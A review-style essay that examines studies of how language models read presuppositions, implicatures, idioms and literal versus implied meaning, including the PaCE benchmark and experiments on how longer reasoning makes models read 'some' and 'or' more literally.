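Conditionals can also carry presuppositions, and some of the stronger models accepted more of these than people did. A speaker who says "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up" takes for granted that John has a sister. A speaker who says "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" may take for granted that John has a wetsuit, or only that he has one if he dives. Several theories hold that the grammar produces only the weaker, conditional presupposition and that hearers decide whether to strengthen it. The question of how they decide is called the proviso problem. One answer is that hearers keep the condition if it makes the presupposed fact much more likely, as being a diver makes owning a wetsuit more likely, and otherwise drop it.

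Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, tested this on 120 people and four models with 90 sentences. The sentences paired each of 30 facts, such as owning a wetsuit, with a relevant condition (Jack is a scuba diver), a somewhat relevant one (Tim likes swimming) and an irrelevant one (Sara likes coffee). People and models rated from 0 to 7 how likely the person named was to own a wetsuit, assuming the speaker was honest and reliable. Half of the people, and each model in a second run, also saw a line of background such as "Jack is from Ottawa".

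People gave lower ratings after irrelevant conditions than after relevant ones. Without the background line, their estimated rating was about 3.9 for an unlikely possession after an irrelevant condition, as with Sara's wetsuit, and about 5.3 for a likely possession after a relevant condition. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash instead gave higher ratings after irrelevant conditions. Without the background line, GPT-5 averaged 5.8 after relevant conditions and 6.5 after irrelevant ones, while Gemini averaged 6.6 and 6.9.

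Azin and colleagues treat this as a weakness. GPT-5 rated both Jack's wetsuit and Sara's 6, which they attribute to its reliance on the words "his" and "her". But by the theory they start from, an irrelevant condition should make hearers more confident that the speaker takes the wetsuit for granted, and a reliable speaker would not mention Sara's wetsuit if she had none. People seem to have trusted their knowledge of coffee drinkers more than an odd sentence. Whichever response is better, GPT-5 and Gemini went beyond the conditional presupposition that the grammar supplies, which a preference for literal meaning does not predict.

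The two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, matched people best, but not very closely. The best correlation between a model's ranking of the sentences and people's was 0.38, for Qwen with the background line. The same two models explained their answers worst. Azin and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku, check each explanation against yes-or-no criteria from linguistic theory. With the background line, GPT-5 and Gemini met 63% and 61% of the criteria, and the small models met about 40%.

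The researchers suspect that the small models match people by picking up word associations. They had drawn a similar conclusion in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026), where small models mostly agreed with human judgements but relied on shallow patterns. They also concede that the checklist may reward fluent explanation more than sound reasoning. Two linguistics students who checked a sample agreed with only 79% of Claude Haiku's verdicts.

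## The same sentence in a literal and a conversational context

In the conditionals study, the largest group of models kept to the literal reading and missed what speakers implied. *Born Pragmatic, Trained to Hallucinate?* (2026) reports the opposite fault. Li, Tian and colleagues placed each of about 3,200 sentences in two contexts, one where the speaker implies something and one where the speaker means the sentence literally. All nine models in their main comparison did worse in the literal context. They call it "pragmatic hallucination" when a model reads an implied meaning into a sentence although the context rules it out.

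### Two speakers of "War is war"

The PaCE (Pragmatics-as-Context Evaluation) benchmark uses sentences that people often mean non-literally. Literally, "War is war" is trivial, since everything is identical with itself. When a pacifist says it in a speech about suffering, the audience takes it to mean that war is cruel. When a logic professor says it to illustrate the law of identity, A = A, the audience has nothing further to infer.

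The model reads the context and the sentence "War is war", then picks what the speaker means from two options, "War is cruel" and "War is identical to itself". The options are the same in both contexts, but the first is correct for the pacifist and the second for the professor. A model that has only memorised what people usually mean by "War is war" will pick "War is cruel" both times and get the professor's meaning wrong.

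Linguists chose the sentences, GPT-4 wrote the contexts and options, and three experts checked them. The experts had to reject a literal context if the implied reading had more than a 1% chance of making sense there. For "War is war", they rejected the context "A cold person is speaking" and accepted one set in a logic class. This rule makes the labels clear but leads to odd contexts. For example, "He is an Einstein" is literal in a facility that clones historical figures, and "Stop crying" is literal when an engineer wants to halt a function that plays a sound file called "crying".

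The engineer's meaning in that last example is literal only in a loose sense, because it depends on a file name and not just on the truth conditions of ordinary English. PaCE therefore tests whether a model uses context to choose between two readings, a skill that overlaps with reading literal meaning but isn't the same.

### Nine models, nine negative gaps

Li and colleagues compute accuracy separately for the two kinds of context and subtract:

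context-sensitivity gap = literal accuracy − pragmatic accuracy

Pragmatic accuracy here means accuracy in contexts that suit the implied reading. A negative gap means the model did worse in contexts where it should have used the literal reading.

| Model | Pragmatic accuracy (%) | Literal accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | 84.5 | 78.9 | −5.5 |
| MiniMax-01 | 85.6 | 75.3 | −10.3 |
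| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 74.3 | −10.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.3 | 76.3 | −11.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.5 | 77.7 | −12.8 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 85.9 | 72.9 | −13.0 |
| Claude Haiku | 87.3 | 72.8 | −14.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.0 | 74.1 | −16.9 |
| Doubao-seed-1.6 | 88.6 | 70.5 | −18.0 |

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. These nine gaps average −12.6, but the average given in the text is −14.0. The sentence total in the text is 3,125, but the four categories add up to 3,215. The Claude model is listed as version 3.5 in some places and 4.5 in others. These inconsistencies don't change the sign of any gap, but they are a reason not to rely on differences of a point or two.

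The gap varies much more between kinds of sentence than between models:

| Category | Example | Range of gaps | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech acts | "Can you reach the salt?" | +2.0 to +15.1 | +8.6 |
| Implicature | "I ate some of the doughnut." | −12.7 to +3.1 | −6.2 |
| Deixis | "He is a lion." | −28.6 to −8.9 | −17.5 |
| Presupposition | "Stop scratching the paint." | −46.0 to −18.1 | −28.4 |

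(Deixis is the use of words like "here" and "you", whose reference depends on the situation. The benchmark files metaphors under it as well.)

Results within the implicature row differ by type. On scalar implicatures, the "some, so not all" type, all nine models did better in literal contexts, scoring 94.0% to 99.3%, than in pragmatic ones, where they scored 64.7% to 86.7%. These PaCE results, on the textbook case of implied meaning, match the conditionals study's finding that models lean literal. With irony, the models leaned the other way. For sentences often used as sarcastic criticism, they recognised the sarcasm at least 98% of the time but accepted a sincere use only 42% to 64% of the time.

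The presupposition items look doubtful. PaCE requires the implied option to be false in the literal context, but "He stopped smoking" presupposes that he used to smoke even in a technical setting. A model that picks "He used to smoke" in a laboratory or a courtroom has interpreted the sentence correctly. Li and colleagues' answer key is inconsistent on this point. For "Stop scratching the paint", in the log of a robot that has detected scratching, it counts the presupposition (that scratching is going on) as the right answer. Without the presupposition items, GPT-4o's gap shrinks from −10.4 to −5.7 points.

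### Size, tuning and reasoning

Li and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 30, 80 and 235 billion parameters. Literal accuracy rose from 68.6% to 73.0% and then 76.0%, and it trailed pragmatic accuracy by 21.5, 14.3 and then 13.4 points. They take this as a sign that making the model larger has nearly stopped helping. But literal accuracy still rose by 4.4 points and then 3.0, with the model growing nearly threefold each time. The gap levelled off mostly because pragmatic accuracy, which had dipped at the middle size, recovered at the largest.

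The researchers attribute much of the gap to instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and especially to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The evidence for this is thin. Between the "base" and "instruct" versions of Qwen3-235B, the gap widened from −12.0 to −13.3 points, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 it widened from −16.9 to −18.1. In literal accuracy, the two versions differ by 12 of 3,215 items for Qwen and 32 for DeepSeek. If the base versions were untuned, nearly all of the gap existed before tuning. But they may have been tuned, since the researchers accessed them through the companies' commercial interfaces, under what look like the names of ordinary chat models. In that case the comparison can't show what effect tuning has.

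Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to think step by step raised its literal accuracy from 73.1% to 79.8% and lowered its pragmatic accuracy by less than two points. With Qwen3-Next-80B, the version trained to reason had a gap of only −6.2 points, against −14.3 for the ordinary version. Li and colleagues present this as a success, but the reasoning version's literal accuracy was just 2.7 points higher and its pragmatic accuracy was 5.4 points lower, so it gave more wrong answers overall. Both results fit the finding of *Entertain, then Cancel* that thinking makes most models read more literally.

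### The items that every model failed

All nine models failed on the same 323 items, about a tenth of the benchmark. These include "War is war" in the logic class and "It is what it is". In the literal contexts, the correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.65, and it reached 0.70 for GPT-4o and GLM-4-Plus, which come from different companies.

When nine models all contradict the answer key, the key could be wrong. Li and colleagues tested 200 items on ten native speakers without linguistic training, who scored 97.0% in the literal contexts. Around 20 of the shared failures should have been in that sample, so people must have got most of them right, which makes widespread mislabelling unlikely. However, the researchers told the participants to judge by the scenario alone and ignore how people normally speak. The models got no such instruction in the main test, and nobody knows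 how people would have scored without it.

The examples of shared failures also go in both directions. In one, a meteorologist in a hurricane praises the lovely weather, and the models miss the sarcasm. In another, someone who has left a single crumb says "I ate some of the doughnut", and the models choose "at least some" where the answer key has "not all".

Li and colleagues also report that every model scored either 0% or 100% on several types of sentence. They suggest that the successful models' training data contained similar phrases. A simpler explanation is that each of these types has only one item, so no other score was possible.

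### Telling the model to be literal

Li and colleagues put the most weight on a result from GPT-4o alone, a model from 2024. They told it that it was a literal-minded assistant and should ignore social implications, conversational norms and politeness. Literal accuracy rose from 74.3% to 83.1% and pragmatic accuracy fell from 84.7% to 57.0%, so literal accuracy went from 10.4 points below pragmatic accuracy to 26.1 points above it. They conclude that the model already had the literal ability and that training had made it habitually interpret sentences conversationally.

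The average of the two accuracies fell from 79.5% to 70.0%. GPT-4o gained 281 correct answers in the literal contexts and lost 892 in the conversational ones. The instruction amounted to "choose the literal option", and a model that followed it would show the same pattern of gains and losses even if it could not distinguish a logic class from a peace rally.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates the two things that the gap mixes up. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to models that must decide whether to act. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a model tells two kinds of case apart. The criterion, c, is the threshold at which it switches from one answer to the other. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

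d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½(z(H) + z(F)),

where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For PaCE, let a hit be choosing the literal option in a literal context and a false alarm be choosing it in a pragmatic one. Then H is the literal accuracy and F is 1 minus the pragmatic accuracy. A lower c means a model that is readier to answer literally.

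| GPT-4o | Literal (%) | Pragmatic (%) | Average (%) | Gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 74.3 | 84.7 | 79.5 | −10.4 | 1.68 | +0.19 |
| Strict instruction | 83.1 | 57.0 | 70.0 | +26.1 | 1.13 | −0.39 |
| One worked example | 78.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | −12.4 | 2.09 | +0.27 |

The strict instruction moved the threshold far towards the literal answer and lowered d′. If only the threshold had moved, pragmatic accuracy would have been about 76% at the observed literal accuracy of 83.1%, but it was 57%. The fall in d′ doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o became less capable, because the instruction told it to disregard the social cues that separate the two contexts. But these results are not evidence of a hidden ability to tell the contexts apart. Li and colleagues tried four versions of the instruction, including ones that cast the model as a robot, a judge and a compiler.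 Average accuracy was between 67% and 75%, lower with every version than with the plain question.

Presupposition is a partial exception, because the strict instruction raised literal accuracy by 12 points and lowered pragmatic accuracy by only 6 points. For speech acts, it lowered pragmatic accuracy from 86.5% to 33.9%, presumably because GPT-4o then took requests such as "Can you reach the salt?" as questions about ability.

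The last row of the table gives better evidence of untapped ability. When GPT-4o saw one worked example first, both accuracies and d′ rose. But the gap widened by two points, which counts as worse performance on Li and colleagues' own measure. Their gap behaves like a rough version of c with the sign reversed. A model that guessed at random would have a gap of zero, and so would score better on this measure than any of the nine.

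Other work suggests that instructions often shift the threshold. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different standing instructions. The type of instruction had a much larger and more consistent effect on how ready the models were to refuse than on how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. More explicit wording produced more refusals but did not reliably make the models better at telling the two apart. Dong and colleagues shifted the threshold by altering a model's internal activity, with no significant change in sensitivity.

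### Ordinary contexts

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on PaCE with the sentence hidden, showing it only the context and the two options. It chose correctly in 86.1% of the pragmatic contexts and 90.5% of the literal ones. They infer that the contexts are clear and that a familiar phrase then misleads the model, which is reasonable for the literal contexts. But the result also means that a model can score well on both kinds of context without reading the sentence. For example, the logic class setting suggests "identical to itself" whatever the professor said.

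*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026) reports a similar problem. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B picked the "not all" reading on every scalar item without seeing the sentence that was meant to imply it. A model can therefore score high on implied meaning because it already expects that reading before it sees the sentence.

People can cancel an implicature in everyday conversation. *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) describes one such case, in which "Some students passed" answers the question "Did any students pass?"

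Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, also kept to ordinary scenes and varied the context around 300 everyday questions. In one example, a timid guest asks a host sitting by an open window, "Don't you feel cold?", meaning "Please close the window." The model picks from five readings, including the literal question, and the correct answer is the one that at least four of five human readers chose. On the 400 hardest items, the best of 12 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, while people scored 88%.

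Many of the errors came from reading too much into what was said. When an older sibling confidently offers to carry some of a struggling younger sibling's shopping, people hear an offer of help, but models chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In cases like this, both people and models go beyond the words, but models go further or in a nastier direction. Arai and Ren picked the hard items partly because models and people disagreed about them, so the 67% understates how well models generally do on such questions.

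They also tried prompts that warned against over-reading or against assuming bad intent, and one that set out the steps of a cooperative listener's reasoning. These prompts raised the accuracy of GPT-5-nano, a small model, from 41% to as much as 73% on the full set, but hardly changed the accuracy of large models. This is what we would expect if the small model had a hidden ability, since the instruction didn't favour one answer and total accuracy rose.

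### Idioms that people use literally

Idioms offer a more natural version of PaCE's contrast, because some of them have everyday literal uses. "Against the grain", for example, can describe how a carpenter sands wood or how a manager feels about a decision. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects, not including English. Native speakers wrote sentences that used each idiom figuratively and, where possible, literally. They also revised short dialogues that GPT-5 had drafted. Models chose the phrase's meaning from four options.

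The nine models averaged 62.4% on figurative uses and 45.1% on literal ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.4% and 50.8%, and GPT-5.2 scored 90.9% and 53.2%. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, GPT-5.2 got 97.0% of figurative uses right and 35.2% of literal ones, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Native speakers scored 94% on a sample from nine of the languages, compared with 81% for the best commercial model in each language. Almheiri and colleagues concede that some of the literal options, especially in Japanese, fit the dialogues better than the sentences.

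Almheiri and colleagues measured each model's leaning by asking what an idiom meant without any context, offering only the correct figurative and the correct literal meaning as answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the figurative meaning 89.7% of the time. Mixtral, an older open model, chose it 48.9% of the time and had the best score on literal uses, 64.4%. They conclude that a strong figurative leaning makes models worse at recognizing literal uses.

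That conclusion depends heavily on Mixtral. Across all nine models, the correlation between figurative leaning and accuracy on literal uses is slightly positive, at about 0.2. Without Mixtral it rises to about 0.6, because the stronger models lean figurative and do better on both kinds of use. The leaning does predict the difference between a model's figurative and literal scores, with a correlation of about 0.87. As with PaCE, the leaning reflects a model's threshold, and a model can lean strongly while being better at telling the two uses apart.

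The wording of the question may also matter. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024), in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, gave models English sentences in which each idiom had exactly the same form in its literal and figurative uses, and asked whether each use was literal or figurative. GPT-4o got 87% of each right, and Llama 3.1 405B 88% to 89%. The older Llama 2 models strongly favored the figurative reading. The 13-billion-parameter version was right on 69% of figurative uses and 36% of literal ones. "What does this phrase mean?" sounds like a request for a dictionary entry, so it might bring out a figurative leaning that "Is this use literal?" does not. But the two studies also differ in language and models, so the wording is only one possible explanation.

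PaCE's tuning comparison leaves the origin of such leanings open, but work on small pretrained models points to their early layers. In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models continue sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", where "old" or "sick" fits the figurative reading and "angry" the literal one. They disabled parts of the network at the idiom's words by replacing their activity with an average. Disabling the attention components in one early layer of Llama 3.2 1B cut the probability of figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of literal ones by 0.16. So the early layers were retrieving the figurative meaning and suppressing the literal one. The literal reading still reached the output by a more direct route. When an earlier sentence called for the literal reading, for example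 by describing a vending machine that had just kept the man's coins, the early layers retrieved the figurative meaning less strongly.

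## How longer reasoning changes the reading of "some" and "or"

In the conditionals study, most of the models trained to reason took "if" literally, but those models also tended to be newer and larger than the others. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kou, Yang and colleagues gave the same model the same "some" and "or" items in *Entertain, then Cancel*, with its thinking switched off, cut short or left to run.

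### How the experiment works

A speaker says, "Some teenagers criticize Guy." A second statement reads "Not all teenagers criticize Guy." The model must answer yes or no to "Would you conclude that the speaker believes the second statement is true?" Yes is the pragmatic answer, because it includes the implicature, and no is the literal one. Items with "or" work the same way, with "not both" in place of "not all". The pairs come from IMPPRES, a test set generated from templates.

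The main measure, R, is the share of answers that take the pragmatic reading, averaged over the items. The effect of thinking is the difference

ΔR = R(full thinking) − R(no thinking),

in percentage points, so a negative value means that thinking made the model more literal. The second measure does without a reply. The researchers start the model's answer for it and compare the probabilities of the two options:

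L = log [p(pragmatic option) / p(literal option)].

When L is 0, the two options are equally probable. When L is −1.08, the literal option is about three times as probable as the pragmatic one.

Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, suits the experiment because its reasoning can be turned off. Kou and colleagues could also stop the reasoning after a set number of tokens, the word pieces that models process, or let it finish within a limit of 8,192 tokens. For models without this option, they inserted an empty block where the reasoning would normally go, a format that did not appear in those models' training. For GPT-5 and some others, they compared the lowest and highest effort settings.

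To find out when a reading changes, the researchers kept only the first 32, 64 or more tokens of a finished piece of reasoning, closed it there and made the model answer. Repeating this at successive points gives a curve of R against the length of reasoning. Each point reflects the answer the model gives from that much text, which may differ from what it was about to conclude.

### More literal in most open models, but not in most closed ones

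The table shows the change in pragmatic readings between the least and the most thinking. The last column gives the change in accuracy on LUDWIG, a test of indirect answers such as "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?"

| Model | Thinking compared | "Some" | "Or" | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off, full | −28.2 | −36.4 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | off, full | −51.3 | −46.5 | +2.5 |
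| gpt-oss-20b | low, high effort | −30.8 | −24.7 | +3.2 |
| GPT-5 | minimal, high effort | −20.6 | −18.8 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | minimal, high effort | +2.5 | −20.0 | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | off, on | +8.9 | +1.9 | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | off, on | +16.9 | +4.4 | +5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off, 16,000 tokens | +21.2 | +10.6 | +2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | off, high effort | +16.7 | +7.2 | +2.5 |

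With longer reasoning, 30 of 40 open reasoning models became significantly more literal on "some", "or" or both. Four became less literal, and the rest showed no clear change or changed in only one answer format. The core sets have 26 to 33 items per word, but the effect holds on larger sets. With 300 items per word, Qwen3-8B became more literal by 37.7 points on each word, and Qwen3-32B by 55.6 points on "some" and 52.7 on "or".

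By contrast, among the nine models that the researchers accessed through companies' interfaces, only GPT-5 showed a clear fall on "some", and its successor GPT-5.4 fell only on "or".

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) had already found hints of the effect, using 46 remarks with "some" from recorded telephone conversations. Qwen3-8B accepted the "not all" interpretation of every remark with thinking off, and of 80% after up to 512 tokens of thinking. GPT-5.2 fell from 80% to 67%, and GPT-5.4 fell from 89% to 83%, which is a difference of three remarks. When Kou and colleagues let Qwen3-8B think without a limit on the same material, it accepted only 65%. People scored 100%, but on an easier criterion. A person's rating counted as accepting the interpretation if it was above that person's own average, and half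 of the items each person rated contained a follow-up that cancelled the implicature, which lowered the average.

### Checking for a bias towards "yes" or "no"

Because "yes" is the pragmatic answer on these items and "no" the literal one, a general shift toward either answer would look like a change in interpretation. Kou and colleagues checked for this in three ways. They removed the speaker's sentence but still asked the question, reworded the question so that "no" became the pragmatic answer, and offered a three-way choice in which the second statement must be true, may be true or must be false.

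Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed all three checks. With thinking, it said "yes" more often even when there was no speaker's sentence to interpret, and its pragmatic answers fell by 13.0 points with the reworded question and by 9.7 in the three-way choice. Most of its apparent gain therefore came from saying "yes" more often. Claude Opus 4.8 moved slightly towards the pragmatic answer under both wordings, so its shift looks real but small. DeepSeek-V4 took only the original yes-or-no version, so its result may also reflect a tendency to say "yes" more often.

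On the reworded question, thinking also raised the pragmatic answers of Qwen3-8B, the model on which much of the study relies, by 22.7 points. Thinking thus made the model more likely to say no under both wordings. The three-way choice avoids this problem, and in it thinking still lowered Qwen3-8B's pragmatic answers by 34.0 points on "some" and 13.8 on "or". Of the 24 models that took the full three-way test, 21 became more literal on at least one of the words. The literal shift is therefore real, but the yes-or-no figures for any one model may be too large or too small.

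The three-way choice also has a weakness. The model must assume that the first sentence is true and decide whether the second follows. That is a question about entailment, so the literal answer is correct.

### Inferences that improve with thinking

Thinking helped Qwen3-8B with meanings that depend on context. Its accuracy rose by 10.7 points on metaphors and by 17.5 on a set of indirect replies, such as answering "Do you want a new challenge?" with "I've been so bored at work." On presuppositions it rose by 22.2 points, from 49.5% to 71.8%. The gains on LUDWIG were smaller and, for most models in the table, within the margin of error. On two further sets, one of indirect replies and one of naturally occurring presuppositions, thinking made none of the 14 models tested significantly worse.

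Pairs of ordinary adjectives, such as "good" and "excellent", followed neither pattern. With thinking, the Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more inferred "not excellent" from "good" slightly more often, while the 4-billion version did so less often. The fall in such inferences is therefore specific to "some" and "or", which have counterparts in elementary logic, rather than part of a general shift towards literal meaning. The fall also fits the improvement in literal accuracy that step-by-step reasoning gave DeepSeek-V3.2 on PaCE.

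### Where in the reasoning the reading changes

Brief reasoning made Qwen3-8B more pragmatic. When the researchers cut its reasoning off after 128 tokens, R for "some" rose from 35.8% to 52.0%, but it fell to 1.1% when the model reasoned to the end. R for "or" also rose and then fell.

A separate test with a reasoning budget of 128 tokens gave a larger rise of 37.2 points for "some" but only 4.0 for "or". By 1,024 tokens, the model was more than 20 points below its starting level on both words. The 16-point rise is the better estimate, because the 37.2-point rise comes from the small core set and the budget in that test ended with a message to the model that time was short.

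Two other models, Qwen3-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, showed no early rise, only a fall. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 35.9% to 57.1% within 32 tokens and ended at zero, but these figures cover only the third or so of its shortened traces that gave a valid answer.

Kou and colleagues also classified individual reasoning traces. In 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces, the model gave the pragmatic answer at some early cut and the literal answer at the end. This figure overstates how often the model settled on the pragmatic reading and then dropped it, because a pragmatic answer at any one of up to eight cuts was enough to count. A model that gave the pragmatic answer at random 10% of the time would give it at least once in eight cuts in 57% of its traces. The averaged curves are better evidence.

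The researchers had also predicted that the change would follow phrases like "technically" or "strictly speaking". Such a phrase came before the change in only 20.6% of the traces that changed, and these phrases were at least as common in the traces that didn't.

### Two theories about people

The study takes its central question from a dispute about human listeners. On the effort account, from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, the literal meaning is available first and hearers must work to get from "some" to "not all". On Stephen Levinson's default account, hearers draw this inference automatically, so a hearer who ends up with the literal reading must have cancelled the inference.

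Marty and Chemla (2013), in *Scalar implicatures*, explain that the two accounts make opposite predictions about speed. The literal reading should be slower if the inference is automatic and faster if the inference takes effort. Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some utterances are underinformative*, tested this with sentences like "Some elephants are mammals", which is literally true but misleading because all elephants are mammals. People who rejected the sentence took longer than people who accepted it, and a time limit made acceptance more common. Both results favour the effort account.

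Later work complicates the view that inferring "not all" from "some" takes extra effort. Marty and Chemla had people memorise a pattern of dots while they judged sentences. A harder pattern reduced "not all" readings of "some" but did not affect "only some", which also requires a hearer to rule out "all". They conclude that deciding to draw the inference takes effort, not working it out. Politzer-Ahles and Fiorentino (2013), in *The Realization of Scalar Inferences*, measured how long people took to read short stories, some of which invited the inference. Context affected reading times, but the study found no sign of extra effort at the point where readers drew the inference.

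If a model's thinking is like human effort, the effort account predicts that longer reasoning should produce more implicatures. It did for indirect replies and metaphors, and for "some" in Qwen3-8B during the first 128 tokens. Over the full length of reasoning, the prediction fails for "some" and "or". Kou and colleagues conclude that the default account fits better, because the pragmatic reading comes early and goes away later.

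The view that the pragmatic reading is the default and reasoning cancels it fits Qwen3-32B, which took the pragmatic reading of "some" about 65% of the time without thinking and 15% with it. It fits Qwen3-8B less well, since that model chose the literal reading on most items without thinking. A default that the model needs 128 tokens of reasoning to reach is not automatic in Levinson's sense. The researchers define "default" as whatever a model answers without thinking, which is a weaker claim than Levinson's. On sentences like Bott and Noveck's, Qwen3-8B rarely drew an implicature that reasoning could cancel. It gave the literal answer 96.7% of the time with thinking off, whereas more than half of the adults reject such sentences in every human study that Kou and colleagues cite.

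Both accounts also treat effort as a quantity, but the content of the reasoning seems to matter as much as its length. When the researchers started Qwen3-32B's reasoning with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, R for "some" rose from 15.4% to 29.5%. Sentences of the same length about careful reasoning or strict entailment had no such effect. A thinking model may treat a short question about two sentences as a logic exercise because such questions usually are logic exercises in the material it learned to reason from.

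### Which training makes models literal

Kou and colleagues scored successive versions of several open models with thinking turned off. The results contradicted their prediction that the literal reading comes from reinforcement learning on checkable answers, such as the results of maths problems. In OLMo-3, the share of pragmatic readings of "some" fell from 75.6% in the base model to 39.7% after training on examples of written-out reasoning, but was 78.2% after reinforcement learning on maths applied directly to the same base model. In Tülu 3, the share fell from 46.2% to 14.1% with preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

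A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 rose instead, from 41.0% to 85.9%, so no single kind of training is responsible. The results for OLMo-3 and Tülu 3 also count against Li and colleagues' proposed explanation for PaCE, that tuning a model into an assistant generally makes it read more into sentences.

### Answering before the change of mind

Because the pragmatic reading is present early in the reasoning, Kou and colleagues tested a method that takes the model's answer after 128 tokens and ignores the rest. They apply it when a question asks what the speaker of a "some" or "or" sentence believes. On new items, the method raised Qwen3-8B's share of pragmatic answers from 1.2% to 20.5%, and that of a DeepSeek model built on the same base from 2.2% to 8.1%.

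The researchers report that literal accuracy did not suffer, but it could not have, because the method does not act on any item with a literal answer. It recognises the relevant questions by their wording, but users would not phrase them in a fixed way. Switching thinking off for these questions is simpler and might do at least as well, since Qwen3-8B with thinking off chose the pragmatic reading about 30% of the time for "some" and 37% for "or" on the study's other items. Four other remedies, which the researchers had specified in advance, did not work well enough to reach the final test.

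### Is the literal reading a mistake?

Kou and colleagues point out that the sentence allows both readings, and that a change of reading should not count as a loss of ability. But when they evaluate their remedy, they score the pragmatic answer as correct, which makes 1.2% look like a near-total failure.

*The Cost of the Epistemic Step* (2021) describes repeated findings that people, too, disagree over whether such sentences are true when "all" would also be true. *Some Differences in Some* (2015) found that people fell into three groups when judging sentences like "Some oaks are trees". One group consistently took "some" to mean "some but not all", another consistently took it literally, and the third switched between the two. People who responded faster were more likely to be in the literal group. A model that always reads "some" literally therefore resembles some people, but a population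 of such models would lack the variety found among humans. The new study did not test its items on people, so it cannot show how many would have said yes.

For some items, the literal answer looks like the better one. In one, the speaker says "All teenagers criticize Guy", and the model must decide whether the speaker believes that "Some teenagers criticize Guy" is false. The pragmatic answer is yes, because "some" would imply "not all". But this speaker never said "some", so there is no implicature, and someone who thinks all teenagers criticize Guy presumably also thinks that some do. A model that reasons its way to "no" here has improved, even though its R goes down.

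In Qwen3.8-27B, thinking lowered R for "some" by 59.7 points when both sentences in a pair were negative and raised it by 56.2 points when only the first was, so the two kinds of pair test different things.

The researchers' scenarios about what a speaker knows give a firmer standard because they don't presuppose either reading of "some". If someone has checked every item in a set and says that some are broken, a listener should conclude that not all are. If that person has checked only a few, the listener should not. A panel of annotators judged "some" misleading in all 12 cases they saw of the first kind, where "all" was true, and fine in all 12 of the second. A good reader would interpret "some" differently in the two kinds of case, but the difference for Qwen3-32B with thinking was just 4.2 points. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b it was 84.0 points at low effort and 62.5 at high effort, so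 more thinking made that model worse by this standard.

If a colleague writes that some of the tests failed, a literal reader allows that all of them may have failed. This reading is safe if the colleague hasn't seen all the results, but needlessly vague otherwise.

### When the measure changes the verdict

Kou and colleagues' two measures sometimes disagree. After 32 tokens of reasoning, Phi-4-reasoning's sampled answers were pragmatic on 40.6% of the adjective items, a sharp increase. But L, which reflects the balance of probabilities at the answer position, rose only from −1.08 to −1.00.

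*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) compared two such measures on 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words, such as "good" and "excellent", with 100 sentences per pair. The first measure compares the probabilities that a model assigns to "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" as the sentence after "The movie is good". The second asks the model, in one of three wordings, what it can conclude from "The movie is good". Cho tested six small models from the Flan-T5 and Qwen2 families and counted "not excellent" as correct.

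The overall conclusion is that neither method is consistently better, but the probabilities scored lower than the questions nearly everywhere except in the smaller Flan-T5 models. The two methods also agreed poorly on individual items, with correlations mostly between 0.10 and 0.25.

Both methods have flaws that could produce this pattern. A sentence with "not" may be an improbable continuation whatever the model understands, so comparing the probabilities of two different sentences partly measures which is more common. Rakshit and colleagues avoided this by comparing "Yes" with "No" after identical text, and Llama 2 looked better judged by those probabilities than by its replies. In the prompted version, Cho showed both sentences together and always made the pragmatic one option 1. The Qwen2 models scored close to 100% in several of these conditions, with no variation between word pairs,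 as would happen if a model always answered "1".

A perfect score would not be humanlike, because people readily infer "not all" from "some" but infer "not hot" from "warm" much less often. Literal meaning doesn't settle the answer either, because "The movie is good" entails neither that the movie is excellent nor that it isn't. Cho therefore also measured whether models drew the inference more often for some word pairs than for others. Flan-T5 usually did, by either method. Qwen2's rate varied widely across word pairs when it was asked about one sentence at a time, but hardly at all when its answers were taken from its probabilities.

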